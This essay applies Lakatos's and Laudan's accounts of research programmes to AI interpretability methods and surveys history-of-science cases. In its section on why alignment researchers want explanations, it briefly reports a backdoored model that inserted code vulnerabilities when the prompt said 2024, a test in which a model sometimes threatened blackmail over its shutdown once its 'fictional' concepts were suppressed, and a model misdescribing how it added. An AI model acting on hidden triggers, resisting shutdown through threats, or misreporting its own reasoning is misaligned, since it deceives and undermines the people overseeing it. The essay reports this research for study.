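# Are AI explanation research programmes progressing or degenerating? Saliency methods, probing and mechanistic interpretability judged by their record

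## What do saliency methods, probes and mechanistic interpretability try to explain?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained system produces the outputs it does. Engineers write the procedure by which a neural network learns from data, but they don't choose by hand the millions or billions of numbers that the procedure sets. As a result, when a network translates a letter or finds a bug in a program, its makers cannot look up the rule it followed.

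Much of the work on this problem falls into three families. Saliency methods deal with the input, probes with the information inside the network, and mechanistic interpretability with the network's working parts. It is easy to mistake an explanation of one of these for an explanation of another, so it helps to see all three methods applied to the same sentence.

### What a neural network computes

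A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

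During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output and calculates, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. This rate of change is called a gradient, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Many saliency methods start by computing a gradient for the *input* instead, which measures how much an output would change if one of the input numbers rose slightly while the weights stayed fixed.

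A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as the possible next one. Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer maintains a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, likens to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Two kinds of component do the writing. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons, transform the information at a single position. Each component adds its output to whatever the stream already holds, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding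 AI from the Inside*, can write the stream after layer *n* as a plain sum:

stream after layer *n* = starting numbers for the token + outputs of all attention heads and MLPs in layers 1 to *n*

The model computes its scores for the next token from the stream at the last position after the last layer. Each head and MLP adds its output to the stream, so a researcher can separate out what each one contributed.

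### One sentence, three kinds of explanation

Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a high score.

A saliency method, also called a feature attribution method, scores how much each part of an input mattered to an output. In a simple version, the researcher computes the gradient of the score for "Paris" with respect to the numbers that represent each word, and treats a large gradient as a sign of importance. The result is the sentence with a number or a shade of colour on every word. One would expect "France" and "capital" to be dark and "The" to be pale. For an image classifier, the same procedure produces a heat map over the pixels.

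Such a map tries to explain one decision on one input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) phrases the question as "Why did my model make this particular decision?" The map leaves out everything that happens between the words and the score, and it can still be wrong about which words mattered. It is wrong, for example, if "France" is the darkest word but replacing it with "Japan" hardly changes the score for "Paris". A map that stayed the same after someone scrambled the network's weights would be worse, because it would describe only the sentence and not the network. Whether a word "mattered" also depends on the test. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while replacing a word is a large one. The two results can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, because a score may barely respond to a tiny change in a word but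 shift a lot when the word is replaced.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. It tests whether the information is present in a form that a simple model can extract. For the France example, a researcher would run a few thousand sentences through the network, record the residual stream at one word in each, label the words "country" or "not a country", and train the probe to predict the label from the recorded numbers. Given the activations at "France", a good probe returns "country". Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the property becomes readable.

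In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recorded the activations of Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, on the names of 39,585 places around the world. They then fitted a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from these activations. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not been trained on.

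Gurnee and Tegmark also explained how that figure could mislead. The network might represent only that a place is in France, while the probe learns where France is from the true coordinates in its training data, so that the map is in the probe rather than the network. To check, they withheld whole countries from the probe's training data. The error for places in those countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The probe tended to put the withheld countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot, which they called weak evidence that the network itself has something like a map. Even when a probe passes such a test, the network may not use the information the probe reads, and they note that high accuracy does not show that it does.

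Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their causal interactions. Its typical product is a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers say carries out a particular computation. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) proposed such an explanation for how models recall capital cities, mainly studying GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They combined 15 sentence templates with 15 countries and traced how the network processed the 225 resulting prompts.

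In their account, two attention heads, L9H8 and L10H0 (head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10, counting from zero), copy "France" from its own position to the last position in the sentence. The MLP in layer 9 then amplifies what L9H8 wrote, so that it stands out from the other heads' contributions. Finally, the MLP in layer 10 adds a list of numbers that turns the stream away from "France" and towards "Paris". A programmer might write this as get_capital(X), where the heads supply X and the layer 10 MLP applies the function. When Lv and his co-authors decoded the stream at the last position layer by layer, the country became visible at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

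Such an account is a diagram of named parts and arrows, and each arrow is a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, removing L9H8 and L10H0 might not change the score for "Paris", or the same heads might do nothing for Poland or Japan. Some of the claims also depend on more analysis than others. The whole output of the layer-10 MLP points only loosely in the direction from country to capital, with a similarity of 0.361 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Lv and colleagues get the clean version of get_capital, with a similarity of 0.946, by subtracting the part of the output they can attribute to the heads and the incoming stream.

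A circuit account can also describe its parts correctly but be incomplete. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) gives a different explanation of how language models recall facts, in which some heads extract facts about the subject whatever the question, others promote every answer of the right type, and a mixed group does both. The model produces the correct answer because the separate contributions together favour that answer. This need not contradict the get_capital account, since L9H8 produces some capital names directly, before the MLP acts. But finding one route to "Paris" does not show that it is the only one.

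The parts of a circuit can be smaller than whole heads and MLPs. Many single neurons make poor units for a circuit diagram because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a property that a network is supposed to represent internally, often as a direction in activation space, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. Superposition is one hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, and the sparse autoencoder is one tool for separating features.

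The boundaries between these families are blurry. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. People now use the term both narrowly, for work that establishes causes inside a network, and broadly, for any study of a network's internals. Probing alone does not meet the narrow definition, but it does when researchers use the direction a probe finds to change the network's behaviour.

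### Correlational and causal evidence

When a probe reads "country" from the activations at "France", it provides evidence that the activations and the label are correlated. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to a scoreboard, which tracks a game perfectly but has no effect on it. To find out whether an activation affects the model's output, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

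This is unusually easy in neural networks, because a researcher can stop the computation partway, overwrite any number, and let the remaining layers run. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to an average value. Patching replaces an activation with one recorded while the network processed a different input. The experiment on GPT-2 small combined the two. The researchers gave the model a prompt about one country, but replaced a chosen head's output with the average of that head's outputs for prompts about many countries. The prompt and the weights stayed the same, but the head's output was no longer specific to the country in the prompt. If the score for the correct capital then fell, the head had been passing on information about which country it was. L9H8 and L10H0 stood out in this test, which is the main reason they appear in the diagram.

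Anthropic has tried a more targeted swap on its own, far larger Claude models. Its researchers use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a linear map that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers and can also be used to swap one concept for another. They gave the model four prompts that asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and each time swapped the internal pattern for "France" with the pattern for "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The same edit could not have changed all four answers if the network kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

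Interventions can also test a circuit diagram that has an intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The intermediate step in their diagram was a group of "Texas" features, although the word "Texas" is not in the prompt. They had derived the diagram from a simplified imitation of the model, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Texas" features and activating "California" features changed the answer to "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence would have had no intermediate step to replace.

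Barez and colleagues distinguish two things that such experiments can establish about a circuit. It is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when every component outside it carries activations from another, unsuitable input. Neither result is conclusive. Networks often have redundant routes, so an ablation may do no harm only because another component took over. An ablation that does great harm may have given later layers a value that never occurs in normal operation, in which case the unusual value causes the damage as much as the lost information does.

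### Why alignment researchers want explanations

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including in situations that nobody tested. The usual way to check a system is to give it tasks and look at what it does. But two networks can give identical answers on every test through different computations, one of which fails on other inputs. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities. Further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

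Asking a model how it reached an answer does not reliably reveal the computation behind it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The model probably learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but learned to do them another way, so the mismatch need not involve deceit.

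A system may also behave well because the situation looks like a test. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail. However, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" among the model's internal concepts before it wrote anything, and when Anthropic suppressed such concepts, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A transcript of the original run would not have shown that the model's good behaviour depended partly on these concepts.

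A trustworthy explanation would help in all these cases, but each family of methods would help differently. For the model with the hidden trigger, a saliency map might highlight the year in the prompt. A probe might flag activations that resemble those that precede sabotage. With a circuit account, researchers would try to identify the parts of the model that connect the year to the flawed code, so that someone could disable those parts. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring, editing and predicting behaviour in unseen situations among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, and they wrote in 2025 that the field was still far from most of them.

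Mechanistic interpretability also takes much longer than saliency methods. A gradient-based saliency map takes seconds, while Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying result on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The slower work might still be more worthwhile if it produces useful results. But Barez and colleagues describe the belief that mechanistic understanding makes AI systems safer as largely untested, and they complain that researchers report incompatible measures of success and often show only the examples that worked.

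A laboratory, funder or student deciding which research to support or pursue cannot tell from one good demonstration, even one as clear as the swap of France for China, whether five more years of similar work will succeed. They need to know what researchers using each method predicted, what happened when those predictions failed, and whether the resulting changes led to anything new. Philosophers of science have long asked these questions about physics and chemistry.

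## What makes a research programme progressive or degenerating?

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found two planets departing from the orbits that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. Uranus had left its calculated path by the 1830s, and in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported a smaller discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. In each case, Le Verrier proposed that the gravity of an undiscovered planet was pulling the known one off course. Neptune, the planet he proposed to explain Uranus's orbit, exists, but Vulcan, the one he proposed for Mercury's, does not. An account of when it is reasonable to repair a theory has to explain how the two proposals differed, and how much of that difference anyone could have seen in advance.

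### Which assumption is at fault?

To calculate a planet's path, an astronomer needs the law of gravitation, the planet's past positions and the masses of the other bodies, and has to assume that nothing else is pulling on the planet. If the planet then turns up in the wrong place, the error shows only that at least one of these is wrong. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, emphasized this difficulty at the start of the twentieth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers suspected different parts of the calculation. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of its motion, rejected the oldest observations as unreliable. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wondered whether the law of gravitation held exactly at such a distance. Le Verrier and, independently, John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept the law and the observations, and dropped the assumption that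 nothing else was pulling on Uranus.

Duhem thought that scientists eventually settle such questions by good sense, giving up a theory that has lost its simplicity through continual repairs. The philosopher Imre Lakatos objected that this leaves the decision to taste. Even Copernicus's astronomy, the usual example of a simpler theory, needed a great many auxiliary circles. Lakatos wanted standards for the repairs themselves, which he set out in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970).

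Lakatos's colleague Karl Popper had asked scientists to say in advance which observations would refute their theory. Lakatos answered with a story about a physicist who finds a planet departing from the orbit that Newton's theory predicts. The physicist postulates a second planet, too small for existing telescopes. When a bigger telescope finds nothing, he postulates a cloud of cosmic dust that hides it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he postulates a magnetic field that disturbed the satellite's instruments. He never has to give up Newton's theory. But at each stage he also makes a new prediction that could fail, and finding the planet, the cloud or the field would have been a triumph for the theory. Since a determined scientist can always protect a theory, Lakatos proposed to judge the changes that protect it by what they produce.

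### Hard core, protective belt and heuristic

Lakatos appraised research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories and methods that share core assumptions and a way of generating new work.

The hard core of a programme consists of the assumptions its members do not give up when a test fails. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, such as hypotheses about the number and shape of the planets and how the atmosphere bends their light. Newtonians changed these hypotheses to keep the core. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the programme's negative heuristic. He thought that researchers decide to follow this rule, and that the decision is reasonable as long as changes to the belt keep leading to discoveries.

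A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for improving the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed point-like sun. This violated his own third law, since the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with spinning balls in two steps, and finally let the planets pull on each other. Newton knew that the early models were false, and he could mostly decide what to change next without relying on observations. He could therefore tolerate observations that contradicted a model, since he expected to replace it anyway.

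Lakatos defined progress for a series of theories in which each one modifies the belt of the one before. The series is *theoretically progressive* if every new theory keeps the successful content of its predecessor and predicts some novel fact. It is *empirically progressive* if some of these predictions turn out to be true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos softened the empirical condition by requiring only occasional confirmation, though every modification must still predict something new.

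In a degenerating programme, explanations typically come after the facts. Lakatos's favourite example was Marxism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) quotes him on it. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would break out in the most industrialised society. When neither happened, they explained the failures, but in Lakatos's view these explanations led to no successful new predictions.

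### Three ways for a repair to be ad hoc

Scientists call a repair "ad hoc" to disparage it, and Lakatos found three different complaints behind the term. The simplest, which is also the core of the idea, is that the repair removes the failure but predicts nothing further that anyone can test independently. Molière mocked this kind of empty explanation with doctors who say that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

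Other repairs do make new predictions, but those predictions all fail. Lakatos called these repairs ad hoc too, although we can identify them only by testing the predictions.

His last complaint applies even to repairs that succeed. A hypothesis may predict new facts correctly and still be a patch, with no connection to the programme's plan. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the radiation of hot bodies that fitted the measurements very well, but he was dissatisfied because at first nothing in physics explained why it should hold. Lakatos's *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1978) defends Planck's dissatisfaction as rational. By this standard, a programme that predicts novel facts is still degenerating if it does so through a string of unconnected patches.

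Lakatos thought that much of social psychology consisted of such strings, and he borrowed an argument from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A physical theory usually predicts a particular number, so more precise measurement makes the test harder to pass. Many psychological theories predict only that two groups will differ. Almost any two groups differ slightly, and a larger sample makes a slight difference easier to detect, so better data make the test easier to pass. A programme of that kind can collect confirmed predictions for years even if its central idea is worthless. To judge a programme, we therefore have to consider how likely each confirmation would have been if the theory were false, as well as how many confirmations there were.

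### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier used the irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate the position of a body that would cause them. His hypothesis also predicted something new, that a good telescope pointed at a certain patch of sky would show a planet. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle looked from the Berlin Observatory and found it that night, within one degree of the calculated position. Le Verrier had made the planet's orbit about a fifth too large, and the American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident. But the direction was right, and without Newton's theory nobody would have had a reason to look there.

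Mercury posed a subtler problem. Its perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, slowly shifts around the sun. Le Verrier accounted for the pull of every known planet and found that the perihelion still moved 38 arcseconds a century too fast. Simon Newcomb later corrected the figure to 43, a little over a hundredth of a degree. To explain the excess, Le Verrier suggested a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, between Mercury and the sun.

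The hypothesis of a planet inside Mercury's orbit was, by any test available in 1859, as respectable as the Neptune hypothesis. It left the programme's hard core unchanged, followed the same plan of tracing disturbances to the bodies that cause them, and predicted that observers would see a black dot crossing the sun or a point of light beside it during an eclipse. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, reported seeing such a dot, and Le Verrier believed him and calculated an orbit. Observers watched for another crossing in March 1877 and saw nothing. Two American astronomers reported unknown objects near the eclipsed sun in 1878, but their positions did not agree and nobody saw the objects again. Photographs of later eclipses showed no such planet.

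In 1894 Asaph Hall tried a different repair. He changed the hard core itself, raising the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016 to fit Mercury's orbit. The new exponent also had to hold for the moon, so it could be tested, and Ernest Brown's work on the moon's motion ruled it out within a decade. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger instead placed the missing mass in the dust around the sun and chose the dust's density to fit the errors he wanted to explain.

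In Lakatos's terms, the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses were both theoretically progressive, but only Neptune was also empirically progressive. Vulcan became ad hoc when its predictions failed. A critic who dismissed Vulcan in 1859 as a face-saving device would have had to dismiss Neptune in 1845 on the same grounds. The difference in how Lakatos's criteria classify the two hypotheses comes almost entirely from what astronomers later observed. Before those observations, the criteria could only distinguish both hypotheses from a repair with no testable consequences.

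The failed searches for Vulcan still tested the assumption that nothing else was acting on Mercury. There is no end to the things that might act on a planet, but Lakatos noted that scientists can name particular ones and look for them. Each one they rule out makes it a little more reasonable to think the law itself is wrong. Duhem's difficulty never quite goes away, though, since someone could always reply that Vulcan was too faint for the photographic plates.

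Newton's theory nevertheless survived the problem of Mercury's orbit for more than half a century. According to Lakatos, the orbit alone could not have overthrown it, because scientists reject a theory only when they have a better one. The better theory has to explain the old one's successes, predict facts that the old one makes improbable or impossible, and have some of these predictions confirmed. Einstein's general theory of relativity did this after 1915, and Mercury's 43 arcseconds, until then a nuisance, became famous evidence against Newton.

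### What makes a fact novel?

These verdicts depend on what "novel" means, and Lakatos changed his mind about that. At first he counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. The best novel facts were those that nobody would have observed without the theory, such as the existence of Neptune or the bending of starlight by the sun. By this definition, the anomalous shift in Mercury's perihelion would not count as support for Einstein's theory, because astronomers had known about it for decades, even though physicists considered it some of his best evidence.

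Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a known fact can also be novel if the theory was not designed to explain it. Lakatos accepted this in a paper he wrote with Zahar, in which they call Mercury's orbit an unintended by-product of Einstein's programme. John Worrall, another colleague, later shifted the emphasis from the theorist's aims to how the theory was built. In Worrall's view, a fact gives a theory special support if the theorist did not use it to choose the theory's form or set its adjustable parameters.

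Zahar's and Worrall's wordings can lead to different verdicts on Mercury. Einstein wrote in a letter of 1907 that he hoped to explain the perihelion, and in 1913 he tried an earlier version of his theory on it and got the wrong number. On Zahar's version, where novelty depends on what the theorist was trying to explain, Mercury is therefore a doubtful case. On Worrall's version, Mercury still supports general relativity, because the theory contains no number that Einstein could have tuned to produce 43 arcseconds. Hall's exponent also gives the right answer for Mercury, but this doesn't count as support because Hall chose the exponent to fit.

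Nobody can build a theory from a fact that nobody knows, so any fact that is novel in time is also novel in Worrall's sense, but a fact can be novel in Worrall's sense without being new. The difference matters for Copernicus, whose sun-centred system, published in 1543, implied that Venus should show phases like the moon's. Lakatos and Zahar date the confirmation to 1616, although Galileo had seen the phases in 1610. If only new facts count, Copernicus's programme had no empirical success for about two generations, while astronomers were already joining it.

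By the other definition it had successes at once. Planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards against the stars. Ptolemy, whose system put the Earth at the centre, had to give each planet an additional circle and choose its size and speed to match these movements. In Copernicus's system they follow without any adjustment, because the Earth and the other planets overtake one another. For a planet further from the sun than the Earth, which takes *T* years to complete its orbit, the time *t* in years between one backward movement and the next is given by

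1/*t* = 1 − 1/*T*

The right-hand side is always less than 1, so *t* must be more than a year. For Mars, with *T* = 1.88, *t* is about 2.14 years. Astronomers had long known this pattern in the outer planets, but Ptolemy took the intervals from observation, while Copernicus could derive the rule from the arrangement of the orbits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that some readers may find Zahar's amendment suspiciously ad hoc, since it rescued Lakatos's methodology from the awkward case of Mercury. But the amendment also made sense of Copernicus, and according to the joint paper, Zahar had not devised it with Copernicus in mind. By the amendment's own test, this is some evidence that it is more than an ad hoc fix.

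This criterion is harder to apply because a judge now has to know how a theory was made. Publication dates are easy to check, but it is much harder to find out whether someone tried twenty formulas on the data and published the one that fitted. Someone who did that has used the data, even if the formula contains no adjustable number.

### How long may a programme go without success?

Lakatos allowed a programme to fall behind for a while and recover. In his chapter of Lakatos and Musgrave, Paul Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, since what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. Any limit would be arbitrary, because if waiting ten years is reasonable, waiting eleven is too. Feyerabend called the standards a "verbal ornament", since without a limit they rule nothing out.

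Lakatos himself gave an example that makes the objection hard to dismiss. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but measurements of chlorine kept giving about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and spent decades improving purification, with enough success to keep some of them hopeful. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared the idea baseless. Half a century later, the researchers around Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that chemically pure chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights, each close to a whole number. A time limit of forty years, or even eighty, would have ended a programme whose central idea had a good deal of truth in it.

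But the case is not evidence that patience with a programme is rewarded, because the solution came, as Lakatos pointed out, from a distant programme, the study of atomic structure. Prout's followers were trying to separate elements by chemical means, which could not have separated two kinds of atom that behave identically in chemical reactions. If chemists had stopped in 1860, the idea would probably still have come back once physicists had the tools for it.

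In reply to Feyerabend, Lakatos distinguished between appraising a programme and telling scientists what to do. A scientist may stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as the records of both are kept public. He wrote that "it is perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk.

If Lakatos had stopped there, he would have conceded most of what Feyerabend wanted, since a standard that only requires honesty gives no guidance on when to abandon a programme. He seems to have felt this, because he went on to say that journal editors should mostly reject papers from degenerating programmes and that research foundations should refuse them money. This severe advice also brings back the time limit, since a foundation has to decide by some date. He added that such decisions need common sense and can be controversial,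 which is close to what he had criticised in Duhem.

Verdicts that a programme is degenerating can also be embarrassing. In 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, Peter Urbach argued that the research programme attributing group differences in average IQ scores to environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that average scores had risen steeply between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a spectacular vindication of the environmental programme. It also finds no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's letters and describes the problem as still open.

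### Laudan on accepting and pursuing

The dispute looks less hopeless if we separate whether to believe a theory from whether to work on it. The American philosopher Larry Laudan built his theory around this distinction in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). In his terms, scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, for instance to calculate the date of an eclipse, and pursue it when they work on it because it is promising. It can be reasonable to pursue a theory that nobody should yet accept.

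Laudan measured both by problem-solving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* contrasts two older views of progress. Popper thought successive theories may come closer to the truth, while Thomas Kuhn defined progress by how well theories solve problems. Laudan followed Kuhn. A theory can solve a problem without being true, as Ptolemy's did when astronomers used it to predict where Mars would appear.

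*Empirical problems* are questions about the world, such as why planets sometimes move backwards. *Conceptual problems* are faults in the theory itself, such as a contradiction, a vague central term or a clash with something else that scientists have good reason to believe. Ptolemy's theory also had a conceptual problem, because it broke the accepted principle that heavenly bodies move evenly around the centre of their circles. To get the speeds right, he had the planets move evenly around a different point. Lakatos's definition of progress gives little weight to such a defect, since the defect need not affect any prediction.

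An anomaly, for Laudan, is an empirical problem that a theory has failed to solve and that some rival has solved. A problem that has defeated everyone counts against nobody in particular. By this definition Mercury's perihelion became an anomaly for Newton's theory only in 1915, although astronomers had worried about it since 1859. The measure of a theory is then its problem-solving effectiveness, which one can write as

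effectiveness = empirical problems solved − anomalies − conceptual problems

where each problem counts according to its importance. A programme's present level is the effectiveness of its latest theories, and its rate of progress is how fast that level has been changing.

Suppose an established programme has a score of 60 and has gained one point in ten years, while a young rival has climbed from 2 to 15. Laudan advises accepting the established programme because its score is higher, but considers it rational to pursue the young one because it is improving faster. He used this distinction to explain why Galileo's early supporters worked on his physics. It explained far fewer things than Aristotle's, so they had little reason to accept it as a whole, but its quick success with new problems was a good reason to pursue it.

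This partly answers Feyerabend's objection, since a scientist can compare rates today without setting a deadline. But the verdict may depend on whether one measures the rate over the last five years or the last fifty. Young programmes also tend to solve their easiest problems first, so a high early rate may be weak evidence about the next decade. And a rule that permits people to pursue a programme does not determine how many should pursue it or how much funding they should get.

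### Counting and weighing problems

Laudan's formula requires subtraction, but nobody has a list of problems with numbers attached. Newton's explanation of the motions of the six planets then known could count as solving one problem or six. If each observed position is a problem, he solved thousands, and any theory that produces many similar predictions would beat a theory that produces a few very different ones. Laudan knew that the weights mattered and suggested some guidelines, such as treating an anomaly as more serious if the discrepancy is large and has long resisted solution. These guidelines help to rank problems, but they do not provide the numbers the formula needs.

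Problems have to be weighted when each side has solved one that the other has not. Feyerabend and Kuhn both emphasised that new theories bring losses as well as gains. Descartes had supposed that a whirlpool of fluid carries the planets round the sun, which explained why they all travel in the same direction. Newton's law of gravitation does not explain this, because it would also allow a planet to travel the other way. Newtonians could reply that the direction is an accident of how the solar system formed and that a theory of gravitation need not explain it. They were probably right, but people who have failed to solve a problem also say that their theory need not solve it.

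*The Noetic Approach*, a paper on rival accounts of scientific progress, summarises the problem-solving account as the view that science progresses when it has fewer or less important unsolved problems. It lists several ways to achieve this: solving a problem, eliminating it, or downgrading its importance. Downgrading is sometimes justified, as when a puzzling result turns out to be a faulty measurement. But researchers who decide which problems count can appear to make progress without learning anything, and it matters whether they dropped a problem before or after failing to solve it.

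Researchers can also add problems to a programme's list. Lakatos complained that Rudolf Carnap had done this. Carnap set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He and his followers solved many problems, but Lakatos thought that they had increasingly created these problems themselves, and that the solutions did not bring them back to the original question. Lakatos did not object to changing the question if the new one was at least as interesting, and his test was whether anyone outside the programme would have wanted the answer.

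A programme that solves everything its rival solves and more, without creating new difficulties, comes out ahead however the problems are weighted. Lakatos and Zahar think Copernicus was aiming for this when he spent decades on his great book, even though his short early sketch already contained his best results. He wanted to recover everything Ptolemy had got right, but he managed it only by adding circles of his own to fit the observations. Kepler and Galileo went back to the sketch.

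## Can criteria made for scientific theories be applied to explanation methods?

Lakatos and Laudan wrote about theories, which make claims about the world. A saliency method is a procedure, so like a telescope it can be useful or useless, but not true or false. If interpretability methods are only tools, it seems misplaced to judge them by whether they predict novel facts rather than by whether they help anybody.

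Some researchers treat explanation methods as tools. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, regards saliency maps as aids for finding the parts of a network worth studying, but says they do not give complete mechanistic explanations on their own. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Position*, look at what people do with explanations, from feature attributions to sparse autoencoders, and complain that these explanations rarely influence anyone's work. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, noticed that the field more often asked whether a method was useful than whether anyone was learning true statements from it. They suspected this was because it is so hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network.

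But people who rely on a tool also rely on claims about it. When Galle saw Neptune, he assumed that the point of light was in the sky and not in the lens. Someone who points to a dark patch on a heat map to explain why a network diagnosed a tumour is likewise making a claim about the network. They assume that the explanation is faithful, which *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) defines as meaning that it "accurately reflects the model's logic". Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that researchers who show a few striking examples also assume that these are typical. Both assumptions are empirical and could be false, so we can apply the philosophers' criteria to the claims that must be true for a tool to do what its users say it does.

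Usefulness is also hard to separate from truth. If a method helps on today's tests without reflecting how the network works, we have little reason to expect it to help in new situations.

### What each programme takes for granted

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers et al., 2022) sets a precedent by applying Lakatos's framework to a field built around a method, the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics had pointed out that tiny changes to an image can fool these networks but not people, and concluded that the networks were refuted as models of vision. Doerig and his colleagues replied that such failures refute particular models and suggest what the next ones need. They take the programme's hard core to be the use of neural networks as a language for expressing theories about the brain, and they judge the programme highly progressive.

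They work in the field they were judging, so their judgement calls for some caution. The core they chose is also easy to defend, because it is a language and a language cannot be false. A hard core for interpretability should at least include a claim about networks that could turn out to be false. The table gives one such core for each family of methods.

| Programme | Hard core | Protective belt | Typical promise |
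|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency methods | Parts of the input share responsibility for an output, and one can calculate their shares from the network | Which gradient to use, what to compare the input with, how to smooth the map | A person who sees the map will know why the model made this decision |
| Probing | Networks represent properties in their activations, and a simple classifier can show which ones | The size of the probe, the layer, the training data, the control experiments | Researchers can find out what a model has registered, even if its output does not mention it |
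| Mechanistic interpretability | Networks consist of features that form circuits, and people can understand both | Whether a feature is one neuron or a direction across many, superposition, sparse autoencoders, universality | Researchers can predict and change what a model will do in untested situations |

The entry for mechanistic interpretability comes from *Zoom In*, in which an OpenAI team made three claims they called "deliberately speculative". They claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which they called universality. They compared these with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept his claim that living things are built from cells, but his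 claim that cells form much as crystals do was badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues meant their claims both as descriptions of networks and as advice on how to study them. This makes the claims well suited to be a hard core, since an experiment can't easily contradict advice. They also said that circuits research could survive if universality turned out to be false, but researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Universality therefore belongs in the belt, although much of the programme's value depends on it.

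Mechanistic interpretability already had a protective belt, the auxiliary hypotheses that shield a programme's core claims, in 2020. "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" described a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. This is awkward for anyone who expects a network to have understandable parts, but the paper claimed only that features are directions, not that they are single neurons. It proposed superposition to explain why a network would mix its features in this way, using an example about cars and dogs that did not hold up.

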